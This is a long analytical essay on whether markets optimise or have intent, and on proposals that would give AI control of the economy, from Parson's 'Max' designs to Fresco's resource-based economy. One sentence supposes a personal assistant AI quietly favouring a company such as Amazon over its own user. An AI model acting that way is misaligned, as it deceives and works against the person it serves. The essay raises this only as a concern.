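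A trader "exploits" the market if it can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. Suppose every statement in an endless series is provable, but the market keeps pricing each new one at 60 cents. A program that detects the pattern can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next. It gains 40 cents each time, for ever, and never risks more than 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is an algorithm for setting prices that no fast program can exploit. A market that uses it must therefore eventually price these statements near $1, often long before they are proved.

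Much else follows from that condition. The price of each statement settles over time, and in the limit the prices satisfy the laws of probability. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends towards 10 cents. No individual trader needs to be good at mathematics in general. One may know a trick about prime numbers and another a trick about digits, and the market's prices come to reflect both. This is a very pure form of distributed intelligence, and there is a proof that it works on this narrow task.

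Garrabrant and colleagues were writing about reasoning, so comparing their market with an economy extends their work. The proof doesn't carry over to real markets, mainly because of how the prices arise. A central algorithm goes through the trading programs, adding more over time. It caps their losses, pools their orders, and searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whether the statements turn out true or false. It must read every trader's strategy before it sets a price. No stock exchange can do this, and an economy run this way would look more like central planning than like Hayek's market.

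The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and its results are proved only to hold eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. A real market has a limited number of traders, who may all share a blind spot, and someone who is right can run out of money before the others catch on. Real traders can also change what they are betting on, as when a run on a bank causes the failure that depositors feared, whereas no purchase can change a digit of pi. Finally, the algorithm's prices are probabilities that statements are true, while the price of tin is not, and even a market that forecast perfectly could leave people hungry.

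### Prices that never settle

The tin market has one price, and raising it reduces the shortage. The same kind of adjustment can fail when the price of each good affects demand for the others. The economist Herbert Scarf gave an example in 1960 with three people and three goods. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, as someone might want left and right shoes. The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. All three take prices as given, and nobody bluffs. Supply equals demand for every good only when the three prices are equal.

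Suppose the auctioneer starts with prices of 2, 1 and 1. The first person can sell the unit of good 1 for 2, which buys two thirds of a unit each of goods 1 and 2. The second can afford half a unit each of goods 2 and 3, and the third can afford a third of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. In total, people want exactly the one unit of good 1 available, but one sixth of a unit too much of good 2 and one sixth too little of good 3. So the auctioneer raises the price of good 2 and lowers the price of good 3. But that makes good 1 too expensive, so its price starts to fall and good 2 becomes the most expensive. Later good 3 becomes the most expensive, and then good 1 does again.

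If each price changes in proportion to the shortage or surplus of its good, prices from this starting point cycle forever and never become equal. The sum of their squares stays at 6 (4 + 1 + 1) and their product stays at 2 (2 × 1 × 1). Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would each be about 1.41, so their product would be about 2.83 instead of 2.

This problem also arises with real traders, not just imaginary auctioneers. In 2004 Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues set up Scarf's economy in a laboratory, had people trade in double auctions, and found that average prices circled as the theory predicted. The double auction, which had worked so well for Gode and Sunder's single good, did not stop the circling.

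Computer scientists have also found that the prices that balance every market can be hard to compute. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such prices always exist under certain conditions, but their proof doesn't provide a practical way to find them. In 2006 Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed that for economies like Scarf's, where people want goods in fixed proportions, finding these prices is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in a two-player game. The same year, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that finding such an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the known methods can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Most specialists doubt that there is a fast method, though nobody has proved that one is impossible. Fast methods do exist for some simpler kinds of preference.

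A market is also a physical process that takes time, so if no computer can find the balancing prices quickly, there is little reason to expect that a market always can. The computer scientist Kamal Jain has said that a market can't find what a laptop can't. An AI that tried to compute the same prices would face the same obstacle. However, the results apply to the worst case and to exact or very nearly exact balance, and people can get their bread in an economy that is always somewhat out of balance.

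Some of Hayek's followers would say that none of this applies to him. A reply published by Liberty Fund (2017) says that theorists in his tradition care about how people adapt and discover new knowledge over time, not whether the economy is in equilibrium at a given moment. This is a fair reading of Hayek, who thought equilibrium theory was at most a preliminary to the main problem. But it gives up the mathematical guarantee that markets reach a good result. Kirman (2016), in *Complexity and Economic Policy*, says that economists have always assumed, and never proved, that people left to their own devices will organise themselves into a satisfactory state. Without a proof, we have to judge from evidence whether a particular market reaches a good result.

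### An algorithm that needs institutions

In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept Hayek's picture of the market as a system for processing information and share his doubts about equilibrium theory, but they do not accept that his support for largely unregulated markets follows from that picture. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, summarises their reading as treating the market as an algorithm whose advantages depend on institutions, competition and the type of knowledge involved. Whether to leave a market alone therefore depends on those conditions.

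Competition is the easiest condition to test on the tin market. After the mine closes, many separate mines produce 50 tonnes at a price of 5. Suppose one company then buys all of them. Its costs are the same, but it can now raise the price by selling less, and it makes the most profit by selling about 33 tonnes at about 6.67. The toymaker and the cannery respond to the higher price by using less tin, as Hayek says, but tin has not become any scarcer since the closure. The price still gives them a reason to save tin, but it no longer reflects how scarce tin is. Hayek said that only a competitive industry could test his claims. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, also lists competition and property rights among the assumptions of Hayek's argument.

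Even with plenty of competition, a price can only carry information about things that people can write into a contract. In Bowles's examples, a worker knows how hard she has worked but her employer doesn't, and a borrower knows how he will use a loan but the bank doesn't. The contract therefore leaves out effort and prudence, so the price does too, much as it leaves out pollution. Bowles adds that owners and managers face the same kind of information problem inside their firms that Hayek thought would defeat a socialist planner.

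## Does a market want anything?

When the tin mine closed, the remaining mines and their customers together made up for the loss, though none of them intended to. People who say that capitalism has no intent are thinking of outcomes like this one. Others say that it obviously wants money or growth. Mathematical economics shows that, under certain conditions, a competitive market does maximise something, but not money or growth. Calling what it maximises a goal is a stretch.

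### What a competitive market maximises

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever the person likes better. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that when supply equals demand in every market, the outcome maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from a little more money. An extra pound usually matters less to someone rich, so rich people usually get larger weights.

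Suppose an economy has two people, Ann and Ben, and two goods, bread and coal. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their loaves plus the logarithm of their sacks of coal, so 1 per cent more bread adds the same utility whether they start with ten loaves or a thousand. Ann owns 100 loaves and 80 sacks, and Ben owns 20 sacks and no bread. There are 100 of each good and each person values the two goods equally, so a loaf and a sack sell for the same price, say 1. Ann's wealth is then 180 and Ben's is 20, a ratio of 9 to 1. She sells him 10 loaves for 10 sacks, which leaves her with 90 of each good and him with 10 of each.

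With logarithmic utility, an extra unit of wealth is worth nine times as much to Ben as to Ann, so the weights are 0.9 for her and 0.1 for him. The market maximises this sum:

0.9 × Ann's utility + 0.1 × Ben's utility

We can check this by moving one more loaf from Ann to Ben. His utility rises by about 0.095 and hers falls by about 0.011. If both counted equally, the move would be a clear improvement. With the market's weights, his gain counts for 0.0095 and her loss for 0.0101, so the weighted sum falls slightly. It also falls if a loaf moves from Ben to Ann instead.

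DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, briefly explains why the weights come out like this. If the sum is at its maximum, moving a tiny amount of bread between two people cannot change it, so each person's weight times their marginal utility of bread must be the same for everyone. Shoppers divide their money so that their marginal utility of bread equals its price times their marginal utility of wealth. Everyone pays the same price, so it cancels out, and weight times marginal utility of wealth must also be the same for everyone.

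Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a brief note on Negishi's paper, concludes that the desires of the people with the least need get the greatest weight. This is true of Ann and Ben if we can compare their utilities on a single scale, but the proof doesn't require that comparison. If we doubled all of Ann's utility figures, her weight relative to Ben's would halve and they would still make the same trades.

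Suppose a court rules that 80 of Ann's loaves belong to Ben. Each now has wealth of 100, Ann swaps 30 sacks for 30 loaves, and both end up with 50 of each good. The weights are now 0.5 and 0.5, so the market's supposed goal has changed, even though the people, their tastes, the total stock of goods and the rules of trade are the same as before. Ann may well object to the ruling, but the market has no mechanism for reversing its effect. A planner with an explicit objective function could keep the old weights and try to restore the old distribution.

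Negishi's proof also suggests that the weights are not a goal. He starts with arbitrary weights, finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum, and works out the prices that go with it. He then lowers the weights of people who would spend more than their income at those prices, raises the weights of those who would spend less, and shows that for some set of weights everyone's budget balances. The weights are therefore part of the solution, and nobody in the market chooses them or needs to know them.

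Besides, maximising some weighted sum is easy. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and DeLong notes that every such outcome maximises some measure of social welfare. If an official gave Ann 70 of each good and Ben 30, this would maximise the sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An analyst can always work backwards from an efficient outcome to a set of weights, but the analyst has then supplied the goal, as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

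The claim that a market maximises money or growth is even harder to defend. Each firm in Negishi's model maximises its own profit at the going prices, but he proved that the market as a whole maximises a sum of utilities, and people can get utility from free time. If most workers came to prefer a four-day week to the extra pay, a competitive market could deliver it. Output would probably fall, but the market would still be maximising a sum of utilities.

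### When the market maximises nothing

Negishi's result holds only under conditions that real economies often fail to meet. DeLong's list of these conditions includes the absence of externalities and of market power. In Negishi's model, a person's utility depends only on the goods that person consumes, so the smoke from Ann's coal cannot bother Ben. Suppose it does, and Ben would give up a loaf if Ann burned one sack fewer. Ann would accept, but nobody owns the air and they have no way to make the deal. Both could be better off, which would raise every positively weighted sum of their utilities, so the market is not maximising any of these sums.

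Market power has a similar effect. The company that bought all the tin mines cut output, so some buyers went without tin even though they would have paid more than it cost to dig. Negishi also rules out increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Software often has increasing returns, because the first copy costs a great deal and later copies cost almost nothing. Finally, his result describes only an equilibrium, which traders in an economy like Scarf's may never reach.

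The warning argument is about harm to things that an optimiser does not measure, such as clean air. Negishi's proof is the best mathematical reason for calling the market an optimiser, but it does not apply when prices leave something out, and those are the cases the warning is about. The market can still do harm in those cases, but anyone making the warning argument needs another reason to call it an optimiser. Competition between firms is probably a better one.

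### Rational people, inconsistent market

A goal should also produce choices that are consistent with each other. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that a market's choices can be inconsistent even when those of every person in it are consistent. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want beyond what they already have. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties are certain to carry over from individuals to the whole market. Small price changes cause only small changes in what people want. The total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell. Doubling every price doesn't change what people want, because only relative prices matter.

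Debreu proved that any pattern with these three properties, however odd, could be the excess demand of some group of perfectly rational consumers, at least when no price is too close to zero. The consumers in a market, taken together, may therefore buy one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, then buy the other when they could have afforded the first, which a rational individual in an economics textbook never does.

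An example with two people shows how this happens. Each spends 12 a month on tea and coffee. One wants six packets of tea before buying any coffee, and the other wants six bags of coffee before buying any tea.

| | Tea drinker buys | Coffee drinker buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1: tea costs 1, coffee costs 2 | 6 tea, 3 coffee | 0 tea, 6 coffee | 6 tea, 9 coffee |
| Month 2: tea costs 2, coffee costs 1 | 6 tea, 0 coffee | 3 tea, 6 coffee | 9 tea, 6 coffee |

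In the first month, the pair could have bought the second month's bundle for 21 and had 3 left over, but they didn't. In the second month, they could have bought the first month's bundle for 21, and again they didn't. A single shopper who made these choices would seem to have no settled preference, yet each of these two has a clear preference and sticks to it. Together they buy more tea when tea is more expensive, because coffee is then cheap, which leaves the coffee drinker with money to spend on tea. If an auctioneer tried to fix a tea shortage by raising the price of tea and lowering the price of coffee, the shortage could get worse.

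This does not contradict Negishi. His weights depend on prices as well as on who owns what, so a new set of prices usually brings a new weighted sum. Kirman points out that we can always invent an imaginary person whose best choice matches the market's equilibrium, but the match holds only at that equilibrium. After a change in policy, we generally have no reason to expect that person's new choice to match the market's.

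A community does behave like one consumer under some conditions. *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) proves this for the case where everyone's income is fixed and anyone who spent twice as much would buy twice as much of everything. Ann and Ben meet a related condition that Kirman mentions, because they have identical tastes and each spends half of any income on bread. Kirman thinks few economists would find such conditions plausible.

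Even when a market's total purchases match those of one rational person, that imaginary person's preferences can be the opposite of those of everyone in the market. Kirman credits Michael Jerison with the first numerical example, in 1984. Two people have fixed shares of total income, and their combined purchases look like those of a single rational shopper. That shopper prefers situation A to B, while both real people prefer B. If a market ever had an alien preference, it might look like this, but this one exists only in the economist's reconstruction, and nobody in the example acts on it.

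The theorem shows only what could happen. In practice, most goods sell less when their price rises, and Kirman himself suggests that the differences between people may help make the market's overall behaviour more orderly. Even a market that always chose consistently would not have intent in the sense of representing a goal and acting on it.

### Growth that nobody aims at

Growth is a more plausible goal for capital than for the market system. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx contrasts a peasant who sells corn to buy clothes with a merchant who buys cotton for £100 to sell it for £110. The peasant is finished once he has the clothes. The merchant ends up with money again, and because £110 is as limited a sum as £100, he has the same reason to repeat the process. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits, and he calls capital's growth "automatic expansion".

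Marx puts the will in a person, even though capital as he describes it sounds like an agent with a goal. The expansion of value becomes the owner's "subjective aim", and insofar as he pursues nothing else, he is capital "personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". Marx also says he is describing capital as it appears in buying and selling, and he later traces the increase in value to workers' labour. He therefore seems to give less support than one might expect to writers such as Land, who treat capital itself as the actor.

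Marx's merchant has a reason to keep going, but this doesn't explain why people like him would end up with most of the capital. One explanation is selection. Suppose two firms each start with 100 and earn 10 per cent a year. The first firm's owners reinvest everything, so it grows by 10 per cent a year. The second firm's owners spend most of their profits on themselves, so it grows by 2 per cent. After 30 years the first firm has about 1,745 and the second about 181, which gives the first about 91 per cent of their combined capital. Its owners could have reached this share without wanting it, or even knowing that the other firm existed.

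The joint capital also grows faster over time, by 6 per cent in the first year and by more than 9 per cent in the thirtieth, although neither firm has changed what it does. Someone who saw only the totals might think the system had become more eager to expand. Faster growth of this kind is a reasonable way to understand the "drive" to expand that Shalizi describes in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, since it requires no purpose in the system as a whole.

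Kuipers claims that Darwinian selection leaves us with corporations that focus on accumulating and protecting wealth. He adds that a corporation has no fixed lifespan, so its growth can compound for many decades. He gives no data on how strong this selection is. Selection needs differences that last, but real firms change managers, lose patents and copy each other. If the two firms in the example swapped growth rates every year, both would have about 562 after 30 years. Even when the difference lasts, the slower firm survives and grows by 81 per cent. It would be in danger only if the faster one took something it needed, such as its customers.

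Selection among firms also differs from natural selection because most business owners are trying to make money. But each aims for a return on their own capital rather than the growth of capital in general. An owner whose firm ruins a rival may consider this a success even if it destroys more capital than the firm gains. The growth of capital therefore depends heavily on what owners intend, though none of them need intend that overall growth.

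### Corporations can form aims

In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that corporate agents really exist, over and above the people who compose them. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, they start with general conditions for being an agent, the same ones List applied to the man who wanted tea, and then argue that organisations can meet them. In a company, sales reports and forecasts could serve as beliefs, and a board-approved target could serve as a desire. Managers then act on the two together.

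A company's aims can also differ from those of its directors. Suppose three directors agree that the company should build a factory only if demand is strong and the loan is affordable.

| | Is demand strong? | Is the loan affordable? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

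If the board votes on all three questions, it contradicts itself. It believes that demand is strong and that the loan is affordable, but it refuses to build. The tea and coffee drinkers' separate choices similarly added up to something no rational individual would do. But the board keeps minutes and has to give the bank a single answer. It can adopt a rule, such as voting on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows. The company will then build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. The tea and coffee drinkers have no such procedure, and neither has any reason to notice the inconsistency.

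Some economists deny that companies have aims. Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts between individuals. O'Reilly blames their paper in part for the focus on share prices. On their view, a firm is much like a small market, and asking what it wants is a mistake. Gindis, in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, describes the definition as partly a response to American politics in the early and mid-1970s. This history is a reason not to treat the definition as a neutral discovery about what firms are, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

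Jensen and Meckling also explain why a firm may not maximise its own value. A manager who owns the whole company and spends £100,000 of its money on a grander office loses the full amount. A manager who owns a tenth of the shares loses £10,000, and the other shareholders lose the rest. Managers with small stakes will therefore tend to spend more on themselves. This tendency is good evidence against the idea that companies single-mindedly pursue profit, but weak evidence that they have no aims, since people often fail to pursue their own aims too. A company could still have aims even if it originates in contracts. Contracts and charters can set up a board, give it authority and require everyone to follow its decisions, and List and Pettit's argument depends on these procedures. Their view seems more convincing for large companies than for a shop with one owner, because the shop's aims are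 just the owner's.

The phrase "no intent" therefore fits the market system best. A price may be a little like a belief, because it rises when tin is scarce, but a market has no equivalent of the board's target, and the weights it implicitly gives people change with their wealth. Capital is a harder case, because its growth has a direction and depends on owners who deliberately seek profit, even if none of them seeks the overall result. The phrase fits large corporations badly, unless Jensen and Meckling are right that a corporation is not an agent and so cannot have aims. An AI that ran the economy would replace a market without intent, but it would also take over decisions from many firms that do have aims, and from the people who own and run them.

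## Which proposals would give an AI control of the economy?

Proposals for a large economic role for AI differ mainly in how much they let it decide. In the mildest, an AI gives advice that people can ignore. In others it adjusts prices or tells firms what to produce, and in the most extreme it owns everything. Zoltan Istvan, the most prominent transhumanist in this debate, would give an AI very little control of the economy, even though transhumanists think technology should take people beyond their present limits, often with the help of advanced AI.

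### Machines that work but don't decide

Istvan (2025), a former Transhumanist Party candidate for US president, predicts in *Let's Build an Automated Abundance Economy* that machines will build homes, grow food, teach children and care for the elderly, probably within five years. Under his plan, private owners would keep the machines and the returns on them. The government would tax or regulate the owners so that part of the wealth reached everyone, mainly as a universal basic income, a regular payment made whether or not people work.

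This plan shares out what the machines make and leaves most economic decisions to the people who make them now. The owner of a robot farm would still choose between wheat and maize, and people would choose how to spend their basic income. Istvan comes closest to giving an AI control when he suggests, in an aside about government, that AI could manage public systems. He also mentions a model in which people vote directly on policies and "intelligent systems" carry them out. Voters would still choose the policies, and he says nothing about an AI setting prices or production, so his plan is not an AI-run economy in the sense used here.

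Istvan has been more radical. In Motherboard's *Eliminating Money, Taxes, and Ownership Will Bring Forth Technoutopia*, written during his presidential campaign, he doubted that capitalism would survive automation and praised a plan to abolish money. He favoured more gradual change after a 2025 debate in London with Aaron Bastani, who argues for "fully automated luxury communism". In *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI*, Istvan (2025) says he wants to keep capitalism for as long as possible because it rewards invention, though he expects it eventually to become something more collective.

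An advisory AI would have slightly more influence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes AI tools that lay out policy options. In one part of *Max*, a 2020 thought experiment, Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagines personal assistants that recommend purchases and, if their users agree, choose for them until the users withdraw permission. He worries that this could slowly weaken people's ability to run their own lives, and that an assistant might quietly favour a company such as Amazon over its user.

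### Max and the dishonest manager

Most of Parson's paper is about a much more powerful system, an AI called Max. He asks whether Max could run the economy better than markets do, and he works through the details more carefully than anyone else discussed here. He thinks Max would have two big advantages, correcting externalities and curbing market power, because it would pursue human welfare intentionally. A market produces welfare, when it does, as a by-product of private decisions. This is a very clear version of the argument from purpose.

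Parson assumes that Max has unlimited computing power, so he can set aside the difficulty of calculating prices that balance every market. He does not assume that Max has the data it needs, which he calls "the weakest and most troublesome link" in the scheme. In his scenario, people still choose what to consume, both because this matters to their liberty and because Max would learn what they want from their choices. Things are still scarce, so there is still money. Fewer people work than today, but enough do that their motives matter, and they mostly work in firms.

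In his first design, Quantity Max, the AI gives orders like an old-fashioned central planner. A bakery receives flour, ovens and staff on a schedule, along with an order for a thousand loaves. Max calculates perfectly, so the right amount of flour arrives, but the manager can put a little less in each loaf and sell the rest, or overwork the staff. More computing power doesn't help, because the calculation was already correct. Max could specify the recipe and watch the ovens, but managers who have some discretion and know things Max doesn't can still use both for their own benefit. If Max takes away all their discretion, there is little point in having managers.

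This objection seems strong if the economy has human managers, but much weaker if it doesn't. Parson says that the problem would change if separate AIs ran the firms, since they might have their own aims, and that it would be limited to individual workers if everyone reported directly to Max. If Max also did the baking, there would be no workers who could steal the flour.

Price Max, the second design, follows the economist Oskar Lange, who proposed in the 1930s that socialist planners could set prices and correct them by trial and error. Max sets the prices of flour and bread, and the bakery decides how much flour to buy and how to bake. As long as the bakery can keep enough of its profit, its manager has a reason to avoid wasting flour and to make bread people like. Max would have to suppress black markets, or people would trade at other prices.

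However, to find the right price of flour, Max needs the information that buyers and sellers would have revealed by trading. If it succeeds, it has reproduced the market price. Parson compares Max to the character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*. He concludes it may be better to let people trade and use the resulting prices.

### Correcting a price

Parson therefore prefers a third design, Pigovian Max, named after Pigovian taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now. Max then adds a tax or subsidy and shows it to them before they commit, perhaps on their phones.

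Suppose a good costs 10 to make, is worth 11 to its buyer, and does 3 of harm to other people. Without Max, the buyer and seller might agree on a price of 10.50 and gain 0.50 each. Other people lose 3, so the sale's harm exceeds its benefit by 2. Max adds a tax of 3. The seller now needs at least 13 to cover the cost and the tax, but the buyer won't pay more than 11, so the sale doesn't happen. Someone else who values the good at 15 will still buy it, and that sale's benefit will exceed its harm by 2.

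Max needs a figure only for the harm, not for what the good costs to make or what it is worth to either buyer. A rough estimate is enough in this example, because any tax between 1 and 5 prevents the first sale and allows the second. The correction can also be a subsidy. Suppose a vaccination costs 10 and is worth 8 to the patient and 3 to the other people it protects. The patient won't buy it at full price, but a subsidy of 3 lowers the price to 7, so the patient buys it and everyone together gains 1.

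Parson thinks a fairly small number of goods, such as fossil fuels, toxic chemicals and fertilisers, may cause most of the harm that needs correcting. If so, most shoppers would rarely notice Max. A sudden large tax on coal could ruin firms and waste their equipment, so Max might phase it in, or governments might deal with coal through ordinary regulation.

Putting a figure on the harm is harder than the example suggests. Scientists can measure how much smoke a factory produces and what it does to people's lungs, but Max also needs an estimate of how much people value clean air. Regulators currently estimate this from surveys and people's behaviour. Parson admits that these methods are crude and controversial, but he is confident that Max could improve on them. People who know that Max will adjust the price afterwards may also bargain less carefully, or rig the first price. Parson says that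 Max might sometimes have to check prices by estimating them itself. It would then be doing Price Max's job and would lose some of the advantage of relying on the market.

Market power causes a similar problem. The company that bought all the tin mines kept the price high by selling less, and a tax on each tonne would make it sell even less. Parson proposes that Max set prices that remove the excess profit, much as regulators do with water and electricity companies. If Max capped the price of tin at 5, its level under competition, the company would profit most by selling 50 tonnes. But Max would have to work out that 5 is the right price with no competing mines to observe.

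Parson acknowledges that Pigovian Max looks more like a comprehensive regulator than a replacement for the market. Owners would still decide what to produce, and buyers and sellers would still set most of each price, so the proposal only partly fits the definition of an AI-run economy. The no-replacement argument also mostly doesn't apply to it, because the knowledge Max uses would still come from the market.

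### Who tells Max what to want?

Max could do much more than tax smoke if it adjusted each transaction separately. It could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more. It could also collect taxes without preventing any worthwhile sale. A fixed tax of 3 on a harmless good that costs 10 would stop a sale to someone who would pay at most 12. Max could instead take 1 from that sale and 3 from a sale to someone who would pay 15, and both would go ahead. It would need to know the most that each person would pay for everything, but Parson suspects that nobody would have much privacy from Max anyway.

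To treat people differently, Max would need an objective function that says whose gains count for how much. In Ann and Ben's market, the weights came from their wealth. Parson wants people to choose such weights openly. He suggests that Max could add up everyone's welfare and that the public could settle most of the rest by setting four numbers:

- how much extra weight to give people who are worse off
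- how much to count the future against the present
- how cautious to be about bad outcomes
- how to weigh material consumption against other things, such as the environment.

A legislature could write the numbers into law and revise them, parties could campaign on them, or juries of randomly chosen citizens could set them. This seems to be an attraction of the scheme, because voters rarely get a direct say in how much an economy should favour the poor or protect future generations.

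But Max also has to work out what is good for each person, and purchases aren't always a reliable guide, because people buy things that harm them and regret not saving for retirement. Parson imagines Max raising the price of each further drink over an evening. To keep Max from imposing other people's values, he suggests a personal AI called Mini-Max, which would learn what its user wants on reflection and pass on only what Max needs. A person who wants to drink less might welcome the higher price, but someone who disagrees with Mini-Max about what they really want would presumably object to it.

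Max is supposed to stop companies from seeking profits through political favours and market power, but Parson points out that setting its objective function would be the biggest opportunity to do so. Anyone who could bias Max slightly could become enormously rich or reshape society, and Max's reputation as a neutral machine could hide what they had done. A favour for one company would be hard to slip into four public numbers, but there are many technical steps between those numbers and the tax on a particular loaf, and few voters could follow them. Parson recommends transparency and a way for people to challenge decisions, and admits that beyond this he can mostly only urge vigilance. That is a serious gap, since the case for Max depends on its having the right purpose.

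Max threatens liberty partly because each extension of its powers can seem reasonable. Managers sometimes make their staff miserable, so Max could impose what Parson calls an "unhappy worker tax". People also harm each other outside work, so somebody might next want Max to tax secret vices, bad tempers or unpopular religious beliefs. Because Max could adjust what each person earns and pays, it could punish someone without forbidding anything. Colleagues who had lived in the Soviet Union or similar states, or whose families had, told Parson that seriously proposing to adopt Max would be naive about how it could lead to tyranny. He replies that Pigovian Max resembles a sales tax, which liberal democracies already accept, but he agrees that much depends on the details.

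Parson also worries about innovation. The second and third designs only set or adjust prices for goods that firms already offer, and critics found earlier planned economies dull and rigid. Max could encourage small changes by suggesting a new product to a firm, setting a favourable price for it and watching what happened. For larger inventions, it could award prizes instead of patents, or do the research itself. Parson's subtler concern is that people often create things because something frustrates them. If Max reliably supplied new products, people might have fewer frustrations and less reason to change their society.

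Parson doesn't expect that a country would simply vote for Max. Voters would want proof that it worked, which would require years of testing that its opponents would try to block. He thinks overcoming them would probably take a severe economic crisis. Small communities could try it first, or a government could take over the planning systems of a few dominant companies, though he warns that this would be a revolution with the usual risks of violence. He also suggests a more limited version that would only allocate investment and would compete with Wall Street. He began with no view on whether Max would be good for people, and he concludes that it could go either way.

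### Planning without a price

The next group of proposals would have planners or machines direct production itself. They are bolder than Parson's and much less detailed.

*AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, a 2018 op-ed by Feng, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI in private hands will produce mass unemployment and a small class of data billionaires. He wants the state to nationalise AI, and compares private ownership of the most advanced systems to private ownership of nuclear weapons. Under China's socialist market economy, he writes, AI could allocate resources by analysing large amounts of data and correcting itself through feedback, which might finally make a planned economy work. His goal is communism, in the sense of an end to wage labour, and his argument does not involve transhumanism.

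Feng calls AI an alternative to market signals but also looks forward to a "planned market economy", so it is unclear how large a role prices would keep. The state would own the AI and control the market, so his proposal would empower officials at least as much as the AI. He also doesn't address the dishonest baker. Data and feedback may help a planner calculate, but Parson's objection to Quantity Max applies even when the calculation is perfect.

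The novelist Iain M. Banks was more explicit about who should choose the goals. His Culture novels are about a spacefaring civilisation of people and AIs in which nobody has to work. In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, he says that planning can beat the free market both in output and on moral grounds, and admits that this view is very unfashionable.

Banks compares the market to evolution because both try everything and keep what works. He would have no moral objection to this if the market never treated conscious beings purely as resources. But he says the market cannot distinguish unused matter from suffering people. For example, an empty warehouse and an unemployed worker with no savings can both show up in a market as something that nobody is paying for. Banks argues that intelligence can look further ahead than evolution and work towards long-term aims. He compares a plan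 to a focused laser and the market to a lamp that shines in all directions.

He praises planning on the condition that citizens take a "continual, intimate and decisive" part in choosing the goals, and in designing and carrying out the plans. He thinks real planned economies always lacked this. His argument from purpose is therefore about the purposes of a whole society, and an AI that chose its own goals would fail his test even if it chose well. Parson's four numbers would meet the condition only in part, since citizens would set the goals but have little to do with the plans.

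Banks's essay defends planning but doesn't say that an AI should do it, so using the essay to support an AI-run economy goes beyond his argument. In the essay, machines too simple to be conscious run the factories, and conscious AIs cooperate with people. The novels are harder to reconcile with his condition. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Culture's most powerful AIs, called Minds, as governing the worlds where its citizens live. The Culture also shares some transhumanist interests, since its people have redesigned glands that produce drugs on demand and can change sex at will, but the case for planning doesn't depend on any of this.

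Jacque Fresco, a self-taught industrial designer, proposed leaving citizens much less to decide. His Venus Project, named after the Florida town where he built it, promotes a "resource-based economy". *Designing the Future* (Fresco, 2007) describes this as an economy in which people get what they need without money, credits or barter, and the world's resources belong to everyone. Istvan, who visited him for the Motherboard article, compares it to a public library where people can borrow any book but own none. Fresco wanted to redesign society rather than the human body, but his ideas appealed to at least one transhumanist.

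The process would begin with a survey of how much food, housing, water and health care everyone needs, and of what the planet can supply. Sensors would then monitor fields, factories and cities worldwide. In farming, for example, they would track soil nutrients, pests and the water table, and computers would respond without waiting for people. Fresco compares this to the nervous system, which he says reacts to an infected toe without a committee meeting. People would gradually play a smaller part in decisions as society moved towards "AI and machine decision-making to manage all resources", but they would choose how to live their private lives.

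A sensor can detect that a field is dry, but it can't determine whether the water should go to that field or to a town, because that depends on how much the crop and the town's needs matter. Fresco thinks that once a society aims at everyone's well-being, the answers become readily available, and that machines will provide information rather than opinion. But his own book includes an opinion about what makes a good building. It says that unnecessary decoration wastes resources and lowers other people's standard of living, so the new cities would do without it. A computer that followed this rule would impose Fresco's taste on people who like decorated buildings.

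Fresco's main answer is abundance. If there is plenty of everything, nobody has to choose between the field and the town or use prices. Parson is sceptical of this in general. Production needs materials that may remain limited however clever the machines are, and people want some things partly because others don't have them. Only so many homes can overlook the same bay. Without money, an AI would need another way to decide who gets them, perhaps a lottery or a waiting list, and somebody would have to choose the method.

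### An owner that nobody can remove

The most complete transfer of control would give an AI the economy's capital as well as its decisions. In one version, the state would take long-term control of all capital just before a superintelligence arrives, then hand that control to the superintelligence under a constitution requiring it to give everyone a roughly equal share. The superintelligence could choose whether to use markets. The state would act early because people who happened to be rich at that moment might otherwise own most of the future and dominate its politics, long after their investments had stopped serving any purpose.

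The usual objection to socialism is that it weakens the incentive to produce. The reply in this case is that efficiency would hardly matter, because a system only 1 per cent as efficient as capitalism with a superintelligence could still give everyone a very good life. This depends entirely on how productive that capitalism would be. If it raised output per person to 10,000 times today's level, 1 per cent of that would still be 100 times what people have now, but if it raised output to 50 times today's level, 1 per cent would be only half of what they have now. The reply also doesn't help with the homes by the bay, because greater output can't create more of them.

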